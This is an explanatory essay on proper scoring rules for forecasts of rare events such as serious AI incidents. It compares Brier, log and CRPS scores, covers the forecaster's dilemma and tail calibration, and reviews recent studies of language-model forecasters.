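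X is the natural baseline for comparison. Anyone who knows the base rate can get a Brier score of 0.00587, which is far better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets for always saying 50%. The usual way to account for this is a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of a forecaster's score to that of a base-rate forecast. Y's skill is 3.7% on the Brier score and 25% on the log score. Y reports the exact true probabilities, so nobody with the same information could do better, and a Brier skill of 3.7% therefore doesn't mean that a forecaster is poor.

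Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared six language models with a constant base-rate forecast. The models had no access to news and were tested on up to 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. On questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, the base-rate forecast had a Brier score of about 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 11% to 15% better. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, so it would have done better by giving the base rate for every question.

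Li and colleagues calculated their base rate from the outcomes of the same questions they were scoring. This does little harm with 1,500 questions and a base rate near one third, but it can make the comparison useless for rare events. If no incident occurs, the base rate calculated afterwards is zero, so it receives no penalty and no forecaster can beat it. For incidents, the scorer should set the reference forecast before any outcomes are known.

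A comparison with the base rate shows whether a forecaster adds anything, but not where the forecaster goes wrong. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who later told Finley's story, published a way to find out in 1973. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event occurred in it. It measures poor calibration, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate, and it measures discrimination. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and is the same for everyone. In the example it is 0.00587. If incidents occur at exactly their true rates, the four forecasters from the earlier table score as follows:

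| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, base rate only | 0 | 0 | 0.00587 | 0.0522 |
| Y, tells the groups apart | 0 | 0.000216 | 0.00565 | 0.0389 |
| Has the groups backwards | 0.002401 | 0.000216 | 0.00805 | 0.1204 |
| Rules incidents out | 0.000035 | 0 | 0.00590 | infinite |

X and Y are both perfectly calibrated, and Y scores better only because its forecasts have higher resolution. The forecaster with the groups backwards has the same resolution as Y, because those forecasts separate the same two groups, and anyone who noticed the error could fix them by swapping the labels. The last row is the most worrying for scoring AI risk, because the forecaster who rules incidents out has a Brier score only 0.6% worse than X's, a difference that would be easy to dismiss as noise.

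### Rare questions among coin flips

Most tests of forecasters mix rare events with questions that could easily go either way. To show how a plain average treats such a mix, Paleka and colleagues use an example of 100 questions, 50 with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second.

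Now suppose one forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate on the coin flips. The average Brier score is (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips, for an average of (0.15 + 0.0475) / 2, or about 0.099. The second forecaster gets the better score because even perfect prediction of the rare events improves the score on those questions by only 0.0475 per question.

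Switching to the log score narrows the second forecaster's lead but does not reverse it. The base-rate forecaster scores 1 bit per coin flip and 0.286 bits per rare question, so predicting the rare events perfectly lowers the average to 0.5 bits. If the second forecaster reaches a Brier score of 0.15 on the coin flips by correctly dividing them into chances of about 18% and 82%, its log score on those questions is 0.688 bits and its overall average is 0.487 bits.

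The problem comes from averaging questions with very different amounts of uncertainty, and the simplest solution is to report them separately. A scorer who needs a single number can divide each group's score by a base-rate score fixed in advance. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that multiplying a proper score by a positive constant keeps it proper. Averaging the two groups then gives the first forecaster a skill of 50% (from 100% and 0%) and the second 20% (from 0% and 40%).

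### The conclave

Calibration is easier to explain than either score, and many evaluations report it. But a forecaster who knows almost nothing can be well calibrated on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a question about each one's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 wins.

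A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95 candidates, and one of the front-runners is elected. Judged by calibration alone, this forecaster looks worse, because 20% of the candidates given a 10% chance won and none of those given 0.5% did.

Both proper scores correctly rank the informed forecaster ahead of the uniform one. The uniform forecaster has a Brier score of 0.0099 and the informed one has 0.0085. The gap is wider on the log score, at 0.081 bits against 0.046. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, the reliability term adds 0.0005 to the informed forecaster's score and the resolution term subtracts 0.0019.

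Part of the apparent miscalibration also comes from having only one conclave. Only one cardinal can win, so the observed frequency among the five front-runners had to be either 0% or 20% and could not have been 10%. Finding out whether the informed forecaster's 10% was too low would take many conclaves. If one of the other 95 cardinals had won this one, the uniform forecaster would have had the better Brier score.

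### The case for each score

Supporters of the log score mainly cite its sensitivity to small probabilities. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes it as better suited than the Brier score to rare events for this reason. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) compares pairs of forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. The Brier score rates both forecasts equally, while the log score ranks the less certain one higher. The paper concludes that the log score is preferable for decisions about high-impact, low-probability events.

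Unlike a Brier difference of 0.0002, a difference in log score also translates directly into a ratio of probabilities. Y's lead over X is 0.0133 bits per release, or 13.3 bits over 1,000 releases. Each bit is a factor of two, so Y's forecasts typically give the full record of what happened about 10,000 times the probability that X's do.

Another argument for the log score is that it depends only on the probability given to what happened. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that, among proper scores, only the log score and its rescaled versions have this property. The property makes no difference on yes-or-no questions, where the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no", but it matters on questions with several severity classes. Suppose one forecaster gives 40% to the class that occurs and 60% to a single other class, while another gives 35% to the class that occurs and 32.5%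 to each of two others. The log score ranks the first forecaster higher (1.32 bits against 1.51, where lower is better). The Brier score ranks the second higher (0.634 against 0.72, where lower is also better) because the first put 60% on one wrong class.

Du sees little reason to count anything except the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, and recommends including the log score in every evaluation. But someone who prepared for the wrong class of disaster because the forecast gave it a 60% probability might think that number should count too.

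One argument for the Brier score is that it limits the penalty for any single question. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives a probability of one in a million to an incident that then happens is penalized 19.9 bits, about half of Y's expected total of 38.9 bits over all 1,000 releases. The largest possible Brier penalty for one question is 1, compared with Y's expected total of 5.65. A single question therefore affects a ranking less under the Brier score, and a typing error can't produce an infinite score.

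Overestimates can also be the worse mistake. If every warning of a 5% risk led a company to delay a harmless product, a score that treated a 5% forecast as twenty times as bad as a 0.1% forecast might reflect the company's interests well. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) similarly advises that the penalty should fit the task and that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

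The log score is the better main score for serious AI incidents, because missing a real risk usually does more harm than taking a precaution. The Brier score is still worth reporting too. If the two scores rank forecasters differently, the likely cause is a handful of very low forecasts, which the scorer can then check. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration.

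### Wrong resolutions and probability floors

A proper score rewards forecasters for predicting what the judge will record, which may differ from what happened. Suppose each event in a set has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and one forecaster says so while another says 1%. If the judge mistakenly records "yes" on some of the questions, the accurate forecaster still scores better under the Brier score as long as those mistakes affect fewer than 0.5% of questions. Under the log score, the limit is about 0.11%. Both limits are below the 1% to 5% error rates that Paleka and colleagues cite for one automated system that resolved questions by searching the web.

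Forecasters who expect some questions to be resolved wrongly have a reason to avoid low probabilities. Paleka and colleagues analyse a model in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the judge records the wrong outcome for a fraction η of questions. Under the log score, a forecaster does better by raising every forecast below 2η/(1 + 2η) to that level, and lowering very high forecasts in the same way. With an error rate of 1%, the best cut-off for low forecasts is 1.96%.

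The average gain is only about 0.0003 bits per question, but to get it the forecaster must stop distinguishing between probabilities below 2%, where forecasts of catastrophe tend to lie. The Brier score pushes forecasts in the same direction, because it is also best when the forecast equals the probability of the recorded outcome.

Checking the records is a better solution than changing the score. When incidents are rare, a second judge who hasn't seen the forecasts can find false incidents with little work by reviewing every "yes". Finding incidents that the first judge missed takes more work, since they could be anywhere among the "no" answers.

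A floor like Metaculus's 0.1% prevents infinite penalties under the log score, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlphaBet* that a log score with a floor is no longer exactly proper. How much this matters depends on what the floor is applied to. If the scorer changes the whole forecast, to 0.1% "yes" and 99.9% "no", all forecasts below 0.1% receive the same score, so a forecaster who believes the probability is below 0.1% still can't expect a better score by reporting a different one.

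If the scorer applies the floor only to the probability of what happened, saying 0% has a better expected score than reporting the true probability whenever that probability is below about 0.27%. A forecast of 0% gets no penalty when the event does not occur and the same 9.97 bits as a forecast of 0.1% when it does. A scorer should therefore apply the floor to the whole forecast, choose it before seeing any outcomes, and set it well below the smallest probability that matters.

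### Using the scores to train forecasters

Developers now use proper scores as rewards when they train language models to forecast. In theory, all strictly proper rules lead to the same forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds in practice. They trained GPT-OSS-120B five times on 7,076 questions drawn from the news, using a different rule each time, and tested it on 965 others. The rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two "beta" scores, which concentrate the penalty on errors in a chosen range of probabilities.

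All five versions beat the untrained model's Brier score of 0.1861. The Brier-trained version scored best, at 0.1648. The log-trained version was next, at 0.1653, and had the best log score and calibration. A repeat of both conditions with three training runs each reversed the Brier ranking, with the log-trained models averaging 0.1651 and the Brier-trained ones 0.1662. Individual Brier-trained runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so random variation between runs affected the Brier score more than the choice between these two rules did. The log-trained models were still better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066 for the Brier-trained ones.

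These results provide little evidence about rare events. The answer was "yes" to 28.5% of the test questions, and Turtel and colleagues clipped forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Their calibration measure sorted forecasts into ten bins, so 0.1% and 9% went into the same one. Even Beta(2,8), the rule they included for its emphasis on low probabilities, puts its greatest weight at 12.5% and very little near zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show which reward would best teach a model to distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

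A detail of the training method can matter more than the scoring rule. Trainers commonly have a model make several forecasts for the same question and reward those that score above the group's average. Many also divide the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change the probability the model learns to report. In effect, it divides the true probability of each outcome by how widely the rewards vary when that outcome occurs, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

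If forecasts cluster around 1%, Brier rewards vary about 99 times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. For an event whose true probability is 1%, Ye and colleagues' formula then gives a training target of about 0.01%. The top answer is "no" at both probabilities, so the hit rate wouldn't show the difference. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, which weren't limited to rare events, the division worsened the models' probability scores but left top-answer accuracy largely unchanged.

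### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of human and AI forecasters, ranks them by the Brier Index, defined as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can make sense of squared probabilities.

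On a single question, the index equals 100% minus the absolute error, so a forecaster who believes a risk is 1% gets a better expected score by reporting zero. The index is therefore not strictly proper, as a reader commented in response to Kučinskas and colleagues, who say it is because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Averaging over many questions before taking the square root makes the incentive to report zero very weak, so the index is harmless for displaying results, but it shouldn't serve as the reward on individual questions.

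The index is no better than the Brier score at showing skill on rare events. On the thousand releases, Y would score 92.5% on the index, while X and the forecaster who rules incidents out would both score 92.3%.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy between the superforecasters and the leading system, from Cassi AI, gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would be unsurprising if the two were equally accurate. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute warned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that many of the confidence intervals overlapped.

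Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in that round, with little updating, and that some AI systems might be copying the market prices shown to them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its point about the old baseline matches the institute's caveat. More recent evidence also suggests near-equality. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters on Metaculus finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant.

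For rare events, a benchmark's mix of questions matters more than its ranking. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1, so the benchmark contains many tail questions, but they barely affect the ranking. If half the questions carried a true risk of 1% and a forecaster gave each of them 0% instead of 1%, the forecaster's average Brier score would rise by 0.00005. The superforecasters' lead over the market price was 0.0173, more than 300 times as much.

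The human sample is also small, with only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions resolved by August 2026. Even if each had been about an event with a 1% chance, the expected number of events would have been 0.57. Parity on ForecastBench is good evidence about ordinary questions, but it doesn't show whether either side can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best humans at forecasting traditional questions, but describes progress in AI itself as an anomaly that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. The forecast of 5% receives a Brier penalty of 0.90 and a log penalty of 4.3 bits, while a forecast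 of 0.5% would have received 0.99 and 7.6 bits. About one in twenty events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should occur, so this miss counts against the forecasters mainly as part of the pattern of underestimates Alexander describes.

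## Giving extreme outcomes more weight without rewarding false alarms

In most sets of questions about rare events, the event doesn't happen in nearly all the cases. Someone who cares mainly about disasters may therefore want to score forecasters only on the releases that caused a serious incident, giving the best scores to those who had assigned an incident the highest probabilities.

Scoring forecasters only on the releases that cause an incident removes every penalty for a false alarm, because it ignores the roughly 994 releases out of a thousand that don't cause one. On the releases that do, forecaster Y has an average log score of about 5.2 bits and forecaster X has 7.4, so Y, who can tell the groups apart, still wins. But someone who gives every release a 99% chance of an incident scores 0.01 bits and beats them both. On the full thousand, the same person averages 6.6 bits, against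 0.039 for Y. The probability of detection has the same flaw, since Finley could have detected every tornado by forecasting one everywhere, every day.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The problem takes its name from *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015). If the public judges forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy, and a skilful forecaster must either do the same or look bad. The paper cites the economists who gained a reputation for foresight by predicting the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the Italian court that in 2012 sentenced six scientists and an official to prison over the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

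A simulation in the same paper shows how badly the ranking can go wrong. Lerch and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers, each the sum of a signal and some noise, with twice as much variance in the noise as in the signal. One forecaster knew the signal and gave the correct distribution around it. Another always gave the overall distribution. An "extremist" knew the signal too, but added 2.5 to it every time, which is two and a half standard deviations of the numbers themselves. For a number, the log score uses the probability density at the outcome:

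| Forecaster | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, largest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Gives the overall distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist ranks last by a wide margin when all outcomes are scored, but first when only the largest 5% are. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal much stronger than the noise, the correct forecaster ranked first on both. So the dilemma arises when outcomes are hard to predict, as AI incidents are.

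A milder version of the same repair keeps every case but counts the disasters more. This also fails, and the algebra is short. Suppose an event has probability q, and the scorer multiplies the penalty by w whenever the event happens. The expected penalty for a forecast f is then

wq × (penalty if it happens) + (1 − q) × (penalty if it doesn't).

Dividing by wq + 1 − q changes nothing about which f is best, and it turns the two weights into probabilities that add up to 1. The forecaster now faces an ordinary proper score for an event whose probability is

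wq / (wq + 1 − q),

and does best by reporting that number instead of q. If incidents count 20 times as much, the best report for a true 5% risk is 51%. An honest forecaster who says 5% has an expected penalty of 4.4 weighted bits, and one who says 51% has 1.9. As w grows, the best report approaches 100%, which is the rule for someone whose score counts only disasters. For a forecast of a number, Lerch and colleagues give the general result: the best strategy is to multiply the true density by the weight function and rescale it.

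The same reversal can occur in real data without anyone gaming the score. Lerch and colleagues compared models that forecast US economic growth and inflation for each quarter from 1985 to mid-2011. A basic model predicted each quarter from the previous few and assumed constant volatility. A flexible version let its coefficients and volatility change over time. Over all quarters, the flexible version had the better (lower) log score for current-quarter forecasts, with 0.833 against 1.044 for growth and 0.047 against 0.224 for inflation.

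They then kept only the worst tenth or so of quarters, those with very low growth or very high inflation. On these quarters, the basic model came out ahead for both variables, at both forecast horizons and under both scores. The restricted scores also implied that all four models in the study predicted inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

A scorer can fairly look at a subset of forecasts if they choose it using something known beforehand. For example, they can check how often incidents followed when Y said 5%, or compare X and Y on the 100 releases that inspectors had flagged in advance. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) choose tail questions before they look at any single outcome, based on the event's probability, which they estimate by running a simulated world many times.

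Even selecting by true risk can make a good forecast look bad, as they discuss. Suppose 100 systems look identical, but half have a 1% chance of failure and half have a 9% chance. The best forecast anyone can make is 5% for each. If the scorer keeps only the systems whose true risk is at most 5%, that forecast is five times too high for the systems that remain. Selecting by features the forecaster can see, such as the type of question or its deadline, avoids this problem. Outside a simulation, a scorer could select by the severity class named in the question, or by a reference forecast filed before the question opened.

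### Weighting the thresholds instead of the outcomes

Severity gives a better way to emphasize extremes, because a question about the size of a loss is really a long list of yes-or-no questions. Will the loss exceed $1 million? $2 million? $1 billion? A forecast of the whole distribution answers all of them, and each answer has a Brier score. Adding up those Brier scores over every possible threshold gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

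CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the loss is at most z, y is the actual loss, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual loss is at most z and 0 otherwise. The score is in the same units as the forecast, such as dollars, and lower is better. If a forecaster names a single number with certainty, the score equals the absolute error.

The threshold-weighted CRPS takes the Brier score for the question "will the loss exceed z?" at each threshold z, multiplies it by a weight w(z), and adds up the results. The scorer can, for example, set w(z) to zero below $100 million and to one above it. The score stays proper because the weight depends only on the threshold, not on the actual loss. Cases with small losses are still scored, so a forecaster who predicted enormous losses in those cases gets a worse score.

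Take an incident that has just happened and will cost $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion, with true probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The chance of exceeding any threshold between $10 million and $100 million is 20%, and that range is 90 million dollars wide. The chance of exceeding a threshold between $100 million and $1 billion is 5%, and that range is 900 million wide. If the loss turns out to be $10 million, an accurate forecaster's CRPS is 90 × 0.2² + 900 × 0.05² = 5.85 million dollars. If it turns out to be $1 billion, the CRPS is 90 × 0.8² + 900 × 0.95² = 869.85 million. Doing this for three forecasters gives, in millions of dollars:

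| Forecaster | Probabilities of $10m, $100m, $1bn | Score only when the loss is $1bn | Expected CRPS | Expected CRPS, thresholds above $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80%, 15%, 5% | 869.9 | 57.2 | 42.8 |
| Omits the worst case | 80%, 20%, 0% | 957.6 | 59.4 | 45.0 |
| Alarmist | 20%, 30%, 50% | 228.6 | 271.8 | 225.0 |

The alarmist ranks first if we score only the billion-dollar losses. Under both versions of the CRPS, the accurate forecaster ranks first and the alarmist a distant last. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the extremist's advantage also vanished under a CRPS restricted to high thresholds. The extremist scored 0.575, while the forecaster who knew the signal scored 0.018 (lower scores are better). In their economic data, the flexible model again mostly performed best.

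The table also shows that the CRPS inherits the Brier score's weak penalty for ruling out a rare outcome. The forecaster who ruled out a billion-dollar loss scores only about 4% worse than the accurate one, or 5% worse on the high thresholds. A log-score version, the censored likelihood score, is stricter. It treats all outcomes below the threshold as one class and applies the log score to that class and to each outcome above the threshold. A forecaster who gave a billion-dollar loss zero probability would then receive an infinite penalty if one occurred.

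The units used to measure losses also affect how much weight each range of outcomes gets. In dollars, the range from $100 million to $1 billion counts ten times as much as the range from $10 million to $100 million, because it is ten times wider. In powers of ten, the two ranges count equally. Neither is wrong, but the scorer should choose the units before seeing the forecasts and disclose the choice.

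Weighting a score doesn't add information, and Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were mostly no better than ordinary ones at picking the better of two forecasts from limited data. If one of the two forecasts is exactly right, a theorem by Neyman and Pearson implies that the best possible test compares the total probability each forecast gave to the data, which the ordinary log score comes close to doing.

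They then built a case meant to favour the weighted scores, with 100 observations and two forecasts that differed only in the upper half of the distribution. When the data had a heavy upper tail, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score ranked the worse forecast first more often as the threshold rose, because that forecast had the lighter tail. Once the threshold is above every outcome in the sample, these scores depend only on how much probability each forecast put above the threshold, and the forecast that put the least there scores best. In the example of the three forecasters, 20 incidents have a 36% chance of including no billion-dollar loss, and in that case a forecast that omits the worst case scores better than an accurate one. A weighted score should therefore be reported alongside the unweighted one, with a threshold that some outcomes can be expected to exceed.

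### What no score can see

Brehmer and Strokorb showed in 2019 that no proper score can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this result and adds that using a collection of scores doesn't solve the problem. A strictly proper score still gives the true distribution a better expected value, but forecasts with badly wrong tails can have expected scores arbitrarily close to it.

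For example, suppose we move one millionth of the probability in the accurate forecast for the incident above from a $1 billion loss to a $1 trillion loss. This adds about $1 million to the expected loss, which an insurer would care about. But it adds only (10⁻⁶)² × $999 billion, or about one dollar, to the expected CRPS, which averages $57 million. Putting more weight on thresholds above $1 billion would enlarge the difference, but a smaller error further out would still barely change the score. The result is about tails in general. We can still score the probability of one stated event, such as a loss above $1 billion, though there may be few cases to score.

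Allen and colleagues propose a two-part check of the tail. One part tests how often extreme outcomes occur, by dividing the number of outcomes above a high threshold by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. If forecasts for 200 incidents imply that 10 will cost more than $100 million, and 16 do, the ratio is 1.6 and the forecast probabilities were too low.

The check on severity uses only the outcomes above the threshold, and measures where each one fell within the forecast's distribution for losses that large. Suppose the threshold is $100 million, and a forecast gave a 10% chance of exceeding it and a 2% chance of exceeding $500 million. If the loss was $500 million, then 8 of the 10 percentage points above the threshold lay below the actual loss, so the value is 0.8. If the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values bunched near 1 mean that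 the large losses are larger than forecast.

Forecasts need to pass both the occurrence and severity checks. A forecaster who doubles every probability above the threshold passes on severity but fails on occurrence. One who gets the average risk right but assigns it to the wrong cases can pass on occurrence and still fail on severity. Allen and colleagues call a forecast tail calibrated if it passes both checks as the threshold rises. They show that ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this, because errors in opposite directions can cancel over the whole distribution without cancelling in the tail.

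The severity check looks only at extreme outcomes, so using it alone could bring back the forecaster's dilemma. The occurrence check prevents this because its denominator includes the probability given in every case, so an alarmist fails it. But a forecaster who always gives the long-run distribution passes both checks, much as the uniform forecaster did in the conclave example. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks within groups of cases that differ in some known way, where such a forecaster usually fails. Each group needs enough extreme outcomes to check, so a scorer has to balance how extreme the threshold is against the size of the sample.

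### Capable models that score better and worse at once

The choice of thresholds can determine whether more capable AI models appear to forecast better or worse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, studied quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop. They gave 29 language models a data series or a description of a situation and asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a later value. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests, and calculated its rank correlation with forecasting performance. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to forecast better.

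Merrill and colleagues' clearest result comes from FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which simulated civilizations grow and collapse. For the four types of question where a decline was common, such as the size of a treasury or territory, they scored the same forecasts in two ways. The correlation with capability was +0.50 using the Brier score at a single threshold, the median outcome, and −0.51 using the CRPS. Over all six types of question, the CRPS correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest.

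The two numbers are compatible because more capable models set their upper quantiles higher. That improves the probability they give to the outcome passing a threshold in the middle of the range. If the growth trend then breaks, the 90th percentile may be far above the outcome, and every threshold in between adds to the CRPS. Unlike the Brier score, the CRPS has no upper limit.

Merrill and colleagues found negative correlations on several other tasks at long horizons:

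| Task | Correlation of capability with CRPS performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FreeCiv, all six question types | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Linear growth with a similar drop | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005 | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
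| Hyperinflation | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |

The simulated epidemics tested what causes the reversal. Each model saw 60 days of rising, unlabeled case numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In all 50 series, a public-health measure later cut transmission and cases fell. The control series grew in a straight line before the same kind of drop. More capable models did better on these, so a drop alone doesn't produce the reversal. The paper reports the control results inconsistently. Its main text gives a correlation of +0.61, one appendix gives +0.52 for a temporary drop and +0.70 for a permanent one, and another appendix reports a null correlation at every horizon. None of these results is negative, so the conclusion still holds.

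The reversal did not appear for influenza. The correlation was +0.14 on modern US surveillance data and +0.22 on historical epidemics, and neither differs reliably from zero. Merrill and colleagues argue that flu doesn't overshoot enough to produce a reversal, since the median overshoot was threefold even in the most explosive historical epidemics. That fits their theory, but the historical result comes from only seven models, and a null result from so few would also fit many other theories.

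In a test on 100 new simulated epidemics, the training that turns a raw Llama 3.1 model into an assistant raised the CRPS at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter version and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter version. Telling models what they were forecasting helped in some cases. Naming the country and start date turned the COVID-19 correlation positive, at +0.39, but naming the hyperinflation episodes made no difference, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 tries when asked about these episodes directly. Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's inflation, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and their medians were about seven million times too high.

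Some of these tasks are subject to the forecaster's dilemma. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth trends had already broken, and every simulated epidemic ends in decline. If every test case is a crash, a forecaster who gives continued growth a fair probability will look worse than one who always expects a crash. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this selection, they can't say how often models would fail in practice.

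The measles data are better evidence because they cover 1,339 combinations of state and season from 1928 to 1962, whether or not the outbreak was severe. In these data, the correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. But the selection still depended partly on outcomes. Merrill and colleagues required a peak of at least 50 cases, and Lee and colleagues point out that the method uses the complete season to place each forecast before the peak.

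Merrill and colleagues also calculated the Brier score for the 16-week measles forecasts at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. More capable models did better at every threshold, with correlations from +0.28 to +0.55, but worse on the CRPS, with a correlation of −0.40. Since the CRPS is the sum of Brier scores over all thresholds, they probably did worse above the 90th percentile, at case counts that few outbreaks reached. Merrill and colleagues recommend the CRPS, the log score or Brier scores at a range of upper-tail thresholds. For these forecasts, a range that stopped at the 90th percentile would have missed the problem.

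The paper's appendix shows that capable models' upper quantiles are generally too low. At 16 weeks, only 21% of measles outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. In FreeCiv the figure was 61%. More capable models came closer to 90% in both. But a few upper quantiles that are too high by a factor of thousands can still make the average error very large, and several models did have average measles errors above 100,000 cases.

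### The November results

In a November 2026 paper that shares three authors with the earlier one, Lee and colleagues also found that the models' upper quantiles were too low. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, averaged over 24 models. For a calibrated forecast, the figure is at most 25%. On the measles data, the figure was 82.3% at 20 weeks, and all 28 models tested were above 25%. Telling the models that the numbers were measles cases didn't fix this on the smaller set where Lee and colleagues tried it.

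But their capability correlations are in the opposite direction from the earlier paper's. On questions about quantities, more capable models had better CRPS results in all three simulators. The correlations were +0.82 in Micropolis, a city-building game, +0.75 in the epidemic simulator Starsim, and +0.59 in FreeCiv, where the correlation was positive at every horizon. However, no model in FreeCiv beat a simple rule that added the average change from other games to the current value. The rule's excess score was 0.070 and the best model's was 0.402, although the rule used information about other games that the models didn't have.

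Several differences in design could explain the change of sign in FreeCiv:

- The earlier questions included the treasury, which fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games. The later questions about quantities left it out. When Merrill and colleagues dropped it from their own analysis, the correlation at the longest horizon shrank to −0.26, which could easily be chance.
- The later paper compared forecasts with 1,000 continuations of each game, whereas the earlier one used a single outcome.
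- Lee and colleagues divided the scores by a typical spread for each kind of quantity, so no single kind could dominate through its units. This can't be the whole explanation, since Merrill and colleagues also found a negative correlation (−0.49) with normalized scores.
- The models differed. The earlier set ran from 114 to 155 on the capabilities index and the later one from 131 to 162.

The epidemic tasks differ even more. Starsim's reports gave the disease's parameters and a population of 5,000, so a model could infer that growth had a limit, and the prompt included any planned vaccination. Merrill and colleagues gave their models only a rising series of numbers. A capable model may plausibly do well when given the mechanism and extrapolate wildly without it, but neither paper directly varied whether the model had that information.

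Lee and colleagues' correlations don't overturn the measles reversal, because they cover only the three simulators. It is also unclear whether capable models tend to overshoot on ordinary outbreaks, as Merrill and colleagues argue, or whether a few absurd forecasts produce most of the effect. Scoring the same measles forecasts in powers of ten would help settle this, because an overshoot by a factor of a thousand would count as three units instead of outweighing every other error. Adding the treasury back to the November questions would test the other main suspected cause.

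## Scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to

More capable models looked better or worse at forecasting measles depending on which thresholds the score included, so a scorer needs a reason to choose some thresholds over others. One practical reason is that people act on forecasts, and each action has a probability above which it is worth taking. A decision-weighted score weights a forecasting error by how much worse it would make people's decisions.

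### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C for certain, and someone who doesn't expects to lose pL. The precaution is worth its cost if pL is greater than C, or in other words if

p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this way of costing decisions to a 1922 paper on weather warnings.

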